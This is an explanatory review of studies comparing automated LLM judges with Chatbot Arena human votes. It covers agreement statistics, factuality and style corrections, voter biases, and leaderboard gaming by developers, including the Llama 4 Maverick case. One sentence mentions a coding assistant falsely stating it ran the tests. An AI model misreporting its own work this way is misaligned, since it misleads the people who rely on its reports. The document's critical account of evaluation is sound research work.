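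None of these figures applies to version 2.0. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran that version's prompts on 22 newer models with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. Kendall's τ with the arena's text leaderboard ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the baseline and averaged 0.48, which means about 74% of model pairs were in the same order as on the leaderboard. The same rankings had an average τ of 0.90 with a ranking built from all the judge's head-to-head comparisons, so a judge's results can be very consistent with each other and still be far from the votes. The benchmark's official judge is a different model and might do better.

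### What a fair test requires

A fair test uses models released after the proxy was finished. A reward model may have trained on votes for older ones, and a benchmark's designers can adjust its prompts, judge and scoring until it ranks the known models in the right order. LMSYS compared two judges on the same 20 models it used to report Arena-Hard's agreement. If it chose GPT-4 Turbo because of that comparison, the reported figure is somewhat too favourable. Han and Kim guarded against this by fixing their instructions, hypotheses and analysis code before collecting the verdicts they reported, though they later dropped one judge after seeing part of the results. Their nine models were also older than most of the judges, so those judges may have seen some of the battles in training.

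A report should give separate results for pairs of models with close scores, because the easier pairs dominate any average. It could give the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order for score gaps of under 10 points, 10 to 20 points and more than 20 points, with the number of pairs in each group. It should also list separately any pairs that the votes can't distinguish, since their right order is unknown.

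The proxy's scores, the Arena scores and the measure of agreement between them all need confidence intervals. Han and Kim resampled battles for the judges and the voters together and found a median τ of 0.67, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.72. Such an interval doesn't include how much τ would vary with a different choice of models, which can matter just as much when there are only nine.

Noise in the human ranking also limits how high a correlation can go. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which covers benchmarks with known answers, estimates this limit by ranking models on a random part of the reference data and comparing the result with the full ranking. The same method would work for votes. If rankings from two halves of the arena's votes correlate at only τ = 0.90, a proxy that reaches 0.88 has little room to improve.

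Finally, the report must state which human ranking it used, including the date, the category of prompts, the treatment of ties and whether style control was on. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* notes that the voting public keeps changing, so the arena's ranking can change even when the models don't. The same proxy may therefore get different results when tested against the April and October rankings.

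## What tests against human votes have found

LLM judges became popular after a 2023 study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. When a grader disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The graders called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, though a fluent explanation can also persuade people of something false.

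The arena's operators adopted the method immediately. That June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed a score based on GPT-4's grades beside each model's rating from human votes.

The test was fairly easy because the six models varied so much, from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained for conversation. Judges did worse in later studies, which compared models that are harder to tell apart.

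### Five judges on 4,000 arena battles

Earlier research had suggested that automated judges can disagree with voters about single battles and still rank the models correctly. In November 2026 Han and Kim published a test of this idea. They preregistered predictions that the judges' median kappa with the voters, which measures agreement on single battles, would be below 0.6, and that their median Kendall's τ, which measures agreement on rankings, would be above 0.8.

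One study used 4,000 battles from a public release of arena votes cast between April and July 2025. The battles covered nine models in 33 pairings, with about 120 battles per pairing. Five automated judges read the same prompts and answers as the voters. Each judge saw every battle twice, once with the answers in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The judging cost about $157 in total.

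| Judge | Kappa | Agreement when the judge picked a winner | Kendall's τ | Model pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

The percentages are estimates from each judge's kappa and tie rate, and assume that voters chose the left and right answers equally often.

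The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median τ was only 0.67, so the prediction that rankings would be stable was wrong. Without Luna, the median τ would have been 0.78, still below the threshold. A majority vote of all five judges also had a τ of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

Randomness in the judges' answers explains little of this. Han and Kim had each judge evaluate 500 of the battles three times, and each gave the same verdict all three times in at least 81% of them.

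Two small, cheap models were the best judges, ahead of the larger Sonnet and Opus. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this.

The choice of the nine models may also have helped the cheaper judges. Voters put models from Google and OpenAI in the top four places and models from Anthropic in the bottom three. Flash-Lite and Haiku gave Google's and OpenAI's models 10–16 percentage points more than voters did, and Anthropic's 10–11 points less, which exaggerated the voters' order without changing it much. Luna gave Anthropic's models about 25 points more than voters did. Moving three models from the bottom of a list of nine to the top reverses 18 pairs, and Luna had 15 pairs in the wrong order, so this preference alone could account for most of its errors. With nine other models, the same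 preferences might have produced quite different correlations.

Luna also ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little. Luna's poor result may therefore come from that setting and not the model.

### What a second judge added

A developer without human votes can check one automated judge's conclusion with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of models where voters had a statistically significant preference. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion only if its preference was also significant.

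| Judge or judges | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring a second judge raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. This supported another registered prediction, but the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't help because both were wrong about the same pair.

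Requiring both judges to agree left most comparisons without a result. A developer who relied on Haiku and required Luna to agree would have lost 15 of 23 conclusions, all of them correct. Without human votes, the developer couldn't know which judge was the bad one. Frequent disagreement is a warning that at least one judge is unreliable, but agreement between two judges doesn't show that voters would agree with them.

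### How many verdicts a judge needed

Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts it took to find the voters' preferred model. They used the 23 pairs in which voters preferred one model by at least 60% to 40%. They drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each pair and looked for the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples favoured the voters' choice.

| Source | 25 were enough | 50 or 100 were needed | 100 or fewer were never enough |
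|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 pairs | 8 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

The two best judges settled 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair, often fewer than the number of human votes required. The other three judges left between a quarter and two thirds of the pairs unsettled after up to 100 verdicts per pair, either because they favored the wrong model or because they rated the two models almost equally.

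A good judge needs so few verdicts partly because judges often produce more lopsided results than people do. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) calls such judges decisive. When voters preferred the stronger of two models about 80% of the time, one of the judges in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Voters have different tastes, which pulls win rates towards 50%, while a judge applies much the same criteria to every battle.

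But these comparisons were easy. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points in Arena score, twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The result is little help in estimating how many verdicts it would take to separate two leading models, or in knowing whether any number would be enough.

Another limit is that Han and Kim tried only one set of instructions. They also dropped one judge, an open model, partway through because they had not opened an account with a company that hosted it. The reason seems innocent, but readers can't know whether that judge would have changed the median.

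Each battle has only one vote. In the battles where all three cheaper judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have picked answers that most people would reject. A second vote on each battle would help distinguish these explanations. Arena's study of twelve judges similarly found that judges agreed with each other against the voter.

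### Charts against correctness

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that automated judges put less weight on presentation than people do. On its site, people upload their own data and compare two complete analyses, each produced by a language model that writes and runs code. A run takes 12 minutes on average, and the PDF reports average 13 pages. The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models.

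The researchers gave 500 of these comparisons to three judges. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users 66.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6%. The table shows how often users and judges picked the analysis with a given feature, leaving out pairs in which the two analyses were equal.

| Feature of the chosen analysis | Users | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
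| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |

On this sample, simply picking the report with more figures would have predicted the users' choices slightly better than any of the judges did.

The sample may be unusual, though, so the gap between users and judges could be smaller on the whole site. Across all 2,038 votes, the analysis with more figures won only 57.2% of the time, and the one with more pages won 50.4%, no better than chance. Users still seemed to like figures for their own sake. After Sun and colleagues adjusted for the models and eight other features, the number of figures still predicted which analysis won, but the number of pages did not.

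In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68–78% of these, and users picked it in 41%. In one case, a user preferred a survival analysis with stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other report. Two of the judges noted that the report they chose didn't mistake a non-significant result for proof that two groups were the same.

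This fits Han and Kim's suggestion, but the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, and no independent statistician checked their decisions. With only 37 cases, the users' 41% could also have come from choosing at random.

The judges' rankings of the 12 models matched the users' ranking only loosely, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.64 for Sonnet, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for Luna. Some of the mismatch comes from noise in the users' ranking. With 500 comparisons, each model appears about 83 times on average, so its rating has an interval of roughly ±75 points, and six of the models are within 81 points of one another on the site's full leaderboard. Even a judge whose preferences exactly matched the users' would probably have ordered some of those six differently.

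### Which part of the procedure matters most

Automated ranking involves choosing a judge and a set of prompts, and deciding how to question the judge and how to turn its answers into a ranking. Two studies varied these choices systematically and compared the resulting rankings with the arena's.

Gera and colleagues, at IBM Research, tested 48 judges on answers from 63 models to the original 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each questioned in four ways. An analysis of those 40 gave an effect size for each choice, on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows how much of the variation in Kendall's τ it explains once the other choices are accounted for:

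| Choice | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Which model judges | 0.81 |
| The combination of judge and question format | 0.78 |
| The question format | 0.51 |
| The method of turning scores into a ranking | 0.02 |

The choice of judge mattered most, but the combination of judge and questioning method also had a large effect, so the best way to question one judge may work poorly for another. The method of turning scores into a ranking made no significant difference.

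A judge's size was a poor guide to its quality. The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B, reached a τ of 0.83. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, slightly above the 0.81 of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times larger.

Gao and colleagues compared 12 judges on 18 models, using prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The table shows the correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the arena's ranking and those of six of the judges, when each judge picked the better of two answers.

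| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The choice of prompts mattered little for the three best judges but a lot for Qwen. Gao and colleagues write that Arena-Hard's prompts always gave better results, but their figures include exceptions. When Llama 3.1 70B graded answers one at a time, its correlation was 0.88 using AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.72 using Arena-Hard's.

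Both studies cast doubt on Arena-Hard's question format, which uses a baseline and five verdicts. Gao and colleagues found that a plain choice between two answers usually worked better than five verdicts. With AlpacaEval's prompts, the five verdicts lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.88 to 0.66 and Llama's from 0.90 to 0.50. Gera and colleagues found that judges did better on average when they graded each answer separately, with a τ of 0.75 for grades from 0 to 100 and 0.74 for labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", compared with 0.71 for Arena-Hard's format. GPT-4o, however, did best with the baseline.

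The studies are less consistent about whether to grade single answers or compare pairs. Gao and colleagues found that strong judges did about equally well either way, while weaker ones usually did better with pairs. They also found that, for a fixed number of judgments, using more prompts is better than comparing more pairs of answers to each prompt.

The method of turning verdicts into a ranking occasionally mattered in these tests. Some judges gave nearly every answer the same grade, so averaging the grades hid small differences between models. When Llama 3.1 70B graded answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, averaging gave a correlation of 0.56, while treating the higher of two grades as a win and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave 0.88.

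The judges also ranked a few models very differently from the voters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranked 27th with voters, but its median rank among Gera and colleagues' judges was 38th. Its short answers had also lowered its rank on AlpacaEval, so length may be part of the explanation. Most of the judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first.

### Models of similar strength

Judges do much worse when models are close together. Gao and colleagues found that Kendall's τ for GPT-4o with AlpacaEval's prompts dropped by about 0.25 on pairs of models within roughly 40 points of each other. The share of pairs it ordered correctly fell from about seven in eight to three in four. Almost every judge they tested declined sharply, even though the test left out pairs that the votes couldn't separate.

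The top fifteen models on the November 2026 text leaderboard were all closer together than that. None of these studies tested judges on those models, but there is little reason to expect a general-purpose judge to put them in the right order.

### Why the headline numbers differ

| Study | Models | Agreement on single comparisons, without ties | Agreement on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (GPT-4, arena votes) | 9 | 87% | – |
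| Gao and colleagues | 18 | – | ρ from 0.28 to 0.94 |
| Gera and colleagues | 63 | – | τ up to 0.83 |
| Han and Kim | 9 | About 54–70% | τ from 0.17 to 0.89 |
| Sun and colleagues | 12 | 66–67% | ρ from 0.46 to 0.64 |

(The range for Gao and colleagues is for plain choices between two answers to Arena-Hard's prompts.)

Judges' agreement with people fell from 87% in 2023 to under 70% in 2026, but the newer studies generally compare models much closer in strength than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B were. Even in 2023, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people only about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched, so the fall doesn't show that judges have become worse.

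Most of the gap between Han and Kim's median kappa of 0.22 and DSArena's 67% agreement comes from the use of different measures. A kappa of 0.22 corresponds to about 64% agreement when the judge picks a winner. Sonnet 5.5, a judge in both studies, agreed with people about 64% of the time in Han and Kim's study and 67% in DSArena's. Its ranking of the models was still closer to the voters' ranking in Han and Kim's study, with a ρ of 0.78 compared with 0.64 in DSArena's.

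The reported figures also differ because some studies report their best judge's result and others a typical one. Gera and colleagues' 0.83 is the best result from 48 judges and several ways of combining their scores, while Han and Kim's 0.67 is a median. The difference nearly disappears when typical results are compared with typical results and best with best. Gera and colleagues' average for each question format was between 0.68 and 0.75, and Han and Kim's best judges reached 0.89.

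The two studies also used different prompts. Han and Kim's judges read the same battles that people had voted on. Gera and colleagues' arena data contained no prompts or answers, so their judges read Arena-Hard prompts instead. The researchers compared the results with votes on the arena's hard English prompts, assuming the two sets of prompts were similar enough. Differences between the sets may partly explain why some judges scored low.

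In all four of the newer studies, different judges produced clearly different rankings, so a developer needs some way to choose a judge. Evidence is mixed on the obvious test, which is how often a judge agrees with voters on single battles. In Han and Kim's study, the judges that agreed most often with voters also ranked the models best. Gao and colleagues found that ordering judges by agreement could give a substantially different result from ordering them by how well they ranked models, even when both comparisons used the same prompts and models.

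Such a test could still rule out the worst judges with few votes. At the agreement rates estimated above, about 140 human votes would usually be enough to show that Flash-Lite agrees with voters more often than Luna does. It would take about 1,000 to show that Flash-Lite agrees with them more often than Sonnet does.

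## What the votes themselves get wrong

All the tests so far treat human votes as the right answer. But voters miss factual errors, like tidy formatting and are not a typical sample of the public, and developers can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. An automated judge that predicted every vote correctly would inherit these faults. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and reward models all favour features such as lists, bold text and emoji, and that adding less than 1% of biased data to a reward model's training can bias it significantly.

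### Factual errors

Checking the facts in an answer is slow, and visitors have little reason to do it before voting. The graduate students who re-judged 160 battles agreed with each other somewhat more often than with the voters, and LMSYS attributed most of that difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 87–89% of battles, compared with 81% for the voters. They preferred it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 83–89%, compared with 76% for the voters. On the arena's scale, the voters understated GPT-4 Turbo's lead over each model by roughly 100 points, though they still put the models in the right order.

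In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that takes such errors into account. A program draws battles at random and extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web. These would include "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "the president is doing a good job." Programs called search agents then look for evidence online and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality.

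By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Text answers averaged five checkable claims, of which 87% were true, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. For models with web search, slightly more of the claims were true, at 89%, but these models made nearly twice as many claims, so their answers averaged about one false claim each.

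A factuality win can be partial, like a reward model's soft vote. If t_A and t_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, A receives this share of a win:

σ((t_A − t_B)/T)

T is a constant that Arena sets so that factuality results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would get 0.82 of a win against one averaging 0.80. Special rules cover answers that make no checkable claims:

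| Checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| In both answers | A share of a win, from the formula |
| In one answer, true on the whole | Tie |
| In one answer, false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
| In neither answer | The battle counts only as a human vote |

A model can therefore avoid losing on factuality by making no factual claims. Arena relies on voters to reject such answers as useless, so it combines votes with factuality instead of ranking on factuality alone.

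The combined rating comes from a single Bradley–Terry fit. For any set of scores, the computer calculates one penalty for predicting the human votes badly and another for predicting the factuality results badly. It then looks for the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × vote penalty + w × factuality penalty

along with a small extra term that discourages extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default.

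Suppose two models face only each other, and the fit averages each penalty over its own battles. If A wins 56% of the human vote but only 40% on factuality, its combined share is 0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 40%, or 52%. Its lead shrinks from 42 points to 14. A would have to fall to 32% on factuality to lose its lead. At the top of the leaderboard, a much smaller deficit on factuality is enough to erase a lead. A model 7 points ahead on votes would lose its lead if it won less than about 47% on factuality.

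A model's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality across models, though noise in both scores probably explains some of the weakness. A correlation across models also can't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as factuality was given more weight. Some decline is expected, since models picked for extreme scores on one measure usually score closer to the average on another. The differences between developers are more informative. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily, and most open models fell to some degree. Preference scores climbed over time for nearly every developer,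 but only OpenAI steadily improved its factuality as well. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series.

The fact-checking is automated, so the factuality score is another proxy. Arena adjusts the agents' probabilities to match a set of claims with verified labels, and argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. But its announcement gives no error rate for the agents. The agents may reject a true claim that is poorly documented online, or accept a false one that many websites repeat. They also don't look for errors that no web page could reveal, such as a coding assistant's false statement that it ran the tests.

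Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic". In its example, a sparse answer that is entirely true wins on factuality over a detailed one that is 90% true, but most people would find the detailed answer more useful. Visitors have to switch the factuality ranking on, and they can't change the 25% weight.

### Style control

Style control was an earlier response to a similar worry. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. The researchers added four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression, for differences in answer length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

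p = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths. Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and its γ is that feature's effect on the vote. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values, which predict how the models would fare if their answers had the same style.

The differences are relative. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap is therefore a 2% difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a 33% difference between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the effects are comparable.

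Answer length had the largest effect on votes, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these effects are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point lead in Arena score.

| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
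|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

(Models could share a rank at the time.)

Formatting could still matter a lot for a particular model. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. A small effect per unit of formatting adds up when a model's formatting differs greatly from its rivals'.

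Rankings could also control for tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each answer, from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. These raw win rates don't separate the effect of tone from the quality of the models. In the regression, positive tone still helped and neutral tone hurt, but both effects were far smaller than that of length. The number of emoji had almost no effect of its own.

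Other arenas make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, and also for loading time, since people may prefer the model that answers first.

By October 2026 the style-controlled ranking was the default view for text, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks. Even a proxy that predicts votes perfectly will therefore not reproduce the default text ranking unless its operators apply the same style correction to its predictions. Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary fit, without style control, in August 2025 because style seemed to affect search answers differently.

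### Is style a bias or part of quality?

The case for style control is that a long, well-formatted answer can look better than it is. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to write more headings, without making it more capable. Removing the effect of style from the score reduces that gain.

The argument against adjusting for style is that presentation helps people. A numbered list is easier to follow than a dense paragraph when someone is repairing a bicycle, and a voter who prefers the list isn't making a mistake. Longer answers can also have more substance, and the regression can't separate length from substance. LMSYS gives the example of an answer with step-by-step reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. The researchers hoped to run randomised trials that would change an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

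Arena has since moved partly towards the second view. In July 2026 it wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", and that the deeper worry was that style could hide errors. Its factuality ranking checks for those errors directly instead of treating style as a sign of them.

The ranking from uncorrected votes is the best guide to which chatbot people will enjoy, since they will see its answers in their original style. The style-controlled ranking is more useful to a developer who plans to specify length and format. Neither ranking shows which model to trust on a tax question, and legal and government questions produced the least accurate answers in Arena's factuality data.

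### Who votes, and on what

LMSYS assumed, without a survey, that its voters would be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. An analysis in early 2024 found that their prompts covered 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the total. But Singh and colleagues argue that the site attracts many developers, which would skew prompts towards puzzles, mathematics and trick questions such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". They cite a release of 33,000 prompts with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of their study, the site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words, so voters could not paste in a long report and ask about it.

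The mix of prompts also changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian would have risen in the overall ranking without improving.

A model that has left the site can't benefit from such changes, because it receives no new votes. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. The battles mostly used one kind of task at first, then shifted to the other. When one model left halfway through, the final ranking of all four was completely different from the ranking when all four stayed. The simulated models' relative skills differed greatly between tasks (one beat another 90% of the time on the first and 20% on the second), so the effect on the real arena is probably much smaller.

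Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. These included 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired.

Some votes are careless. LMSYS developed a test that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags people whose votes are too unusual. In a trial on 50 users, the stricter version flagged 13 of the 25 who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and wrongly flagged one of the 25 ordinary users.

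People might also vote dishonestly to promote or damage a model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, estimated from an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's rank if the site had no defences. The site already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. The researchers worked with the arena's developers on further protection, including logins and tests to tell people from bots, and concluded that these measures made an attack substantially more expensive.

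The top ranks can be fragile even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a very small fraction of the votes, chosen for their influence, could change the order of the leading models. This is a worst case, since the effects of losing votes at random would mostly cancel out. But when two models are nearly level, a few careless or dishonest votes could decide which one ranks first.

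### Testing many versions in private

Honest and careful votes can still produce a misleading leaderboard if developers choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies were doing this. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main arena in March 2025 and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 unreleased models on the main arena between January and March, the small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

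The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and collects about 1,200 votes on each, which gives each score a standard error of 10 points. Chance will push some scores up and others down. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle, so the top variant's score will be about 15 points too high on average.

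| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Fifteen points was enough to move a model up several places on the November 2026 text leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real arena by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model from Cohere. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so part of it probably reflects a difference in quality.

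Their simulation gave much larger gains, but the paper describes it inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another about 50 points from 20. The first gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

The arena also samples some developers' models more often than others'. The highest daily sampling rate was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Because of the arena's weighting, appearing more often doesn't directly raise a score, but it gives the developer more user prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%. They also ran a training experiment to see how much such data could help.

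### Arena's reply

Arena rejected most of the criticism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more models because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also objected that the training experiment measured gains with an LLM judge on Arena-Hard, not with human votes.

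Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

Arena objected mainly to the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind the reply, says the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. It also says the simulation confused variants that score highest by luck, which disappears as votes accumulate, with variants that really are better. Arena considers finding the best variant a legitimate use of a benchmark.

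In Arena's own simulation, which used real arena data, the best of 50 identical variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A simple calculation gives a similar result. The standard error after 3,000 decisive votes is about 6 points, so the best of 50 should look about 14 points too strong, or slightly less if some votes are ties. Arena is therefore probably right that luck can't add 100 points, but even 11 points is more than four times the average gap between neighbours in the November 2026 top fifteen.

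Fresh votes reduce the excess because they come after the developer has chosen a variant. Suppose the best of ten variants looks 15 points too strong after 1,200 votes. If Arena keeps those votes and adds 3,600 new ones, the average excess falls to about 4 points. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the excess at once, but the new score would start with a wider confidence interval.

In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The "preliminary" label it introduced that September applies more broadly, to any model tested anonymously before release, but the rules no longer specify how many fresh votes are enough.

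Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every private variant and to limit how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's rules of April 2026 include neither measure. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, although they can't stop the evaluation of a public one. Even publishing only the number of variants beside each score would let readers make a rough allowance for luck.

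Automated scores could make this kind of selection much easier. A developer who can score a variant in under an hour can try dozens in a week and publish the one whose style the reward model happens to overrate. Only human votes after release would correct that error.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In the best-known case of a misleading score, Meta announced an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. That put Maverick slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the version on the arena, which Meta had described as "optimized for conversationality", wasn't the one people could download.

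The arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. They said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised for human preference, and promised to update their policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The published answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual and often contained emoji (The Decoder, 2025). When the operators tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

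Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later discussed the episode in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who noted that the downloadable version was by then ranked 35th. In remarks that Willison quoted, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He gave this as a reason not to rely too heavily on such benchmarks.

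The downloadable model did better on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the research institute was tracking when the model came out. That ranking combines benchmarks whose questions have known answers and covers a different set of models, so it can't show what Maverick's Arena rank should have been. But it suggests that the tuning changed how much people liked the model's answers more than it changed what the model could do.

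Style control would have corrected some of this, since the experimental version fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting. Collecting new votes would not have helped, because visitors preferred its answers. Arena's current rules require the tested and released versions to match, so a developer can no longer promote one model with another's score. But the developer can still tune the released model to please voters, and a reward model that had learned voters' preferences would also score that model highly.

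## Errors that automated judges share, and what training against them does

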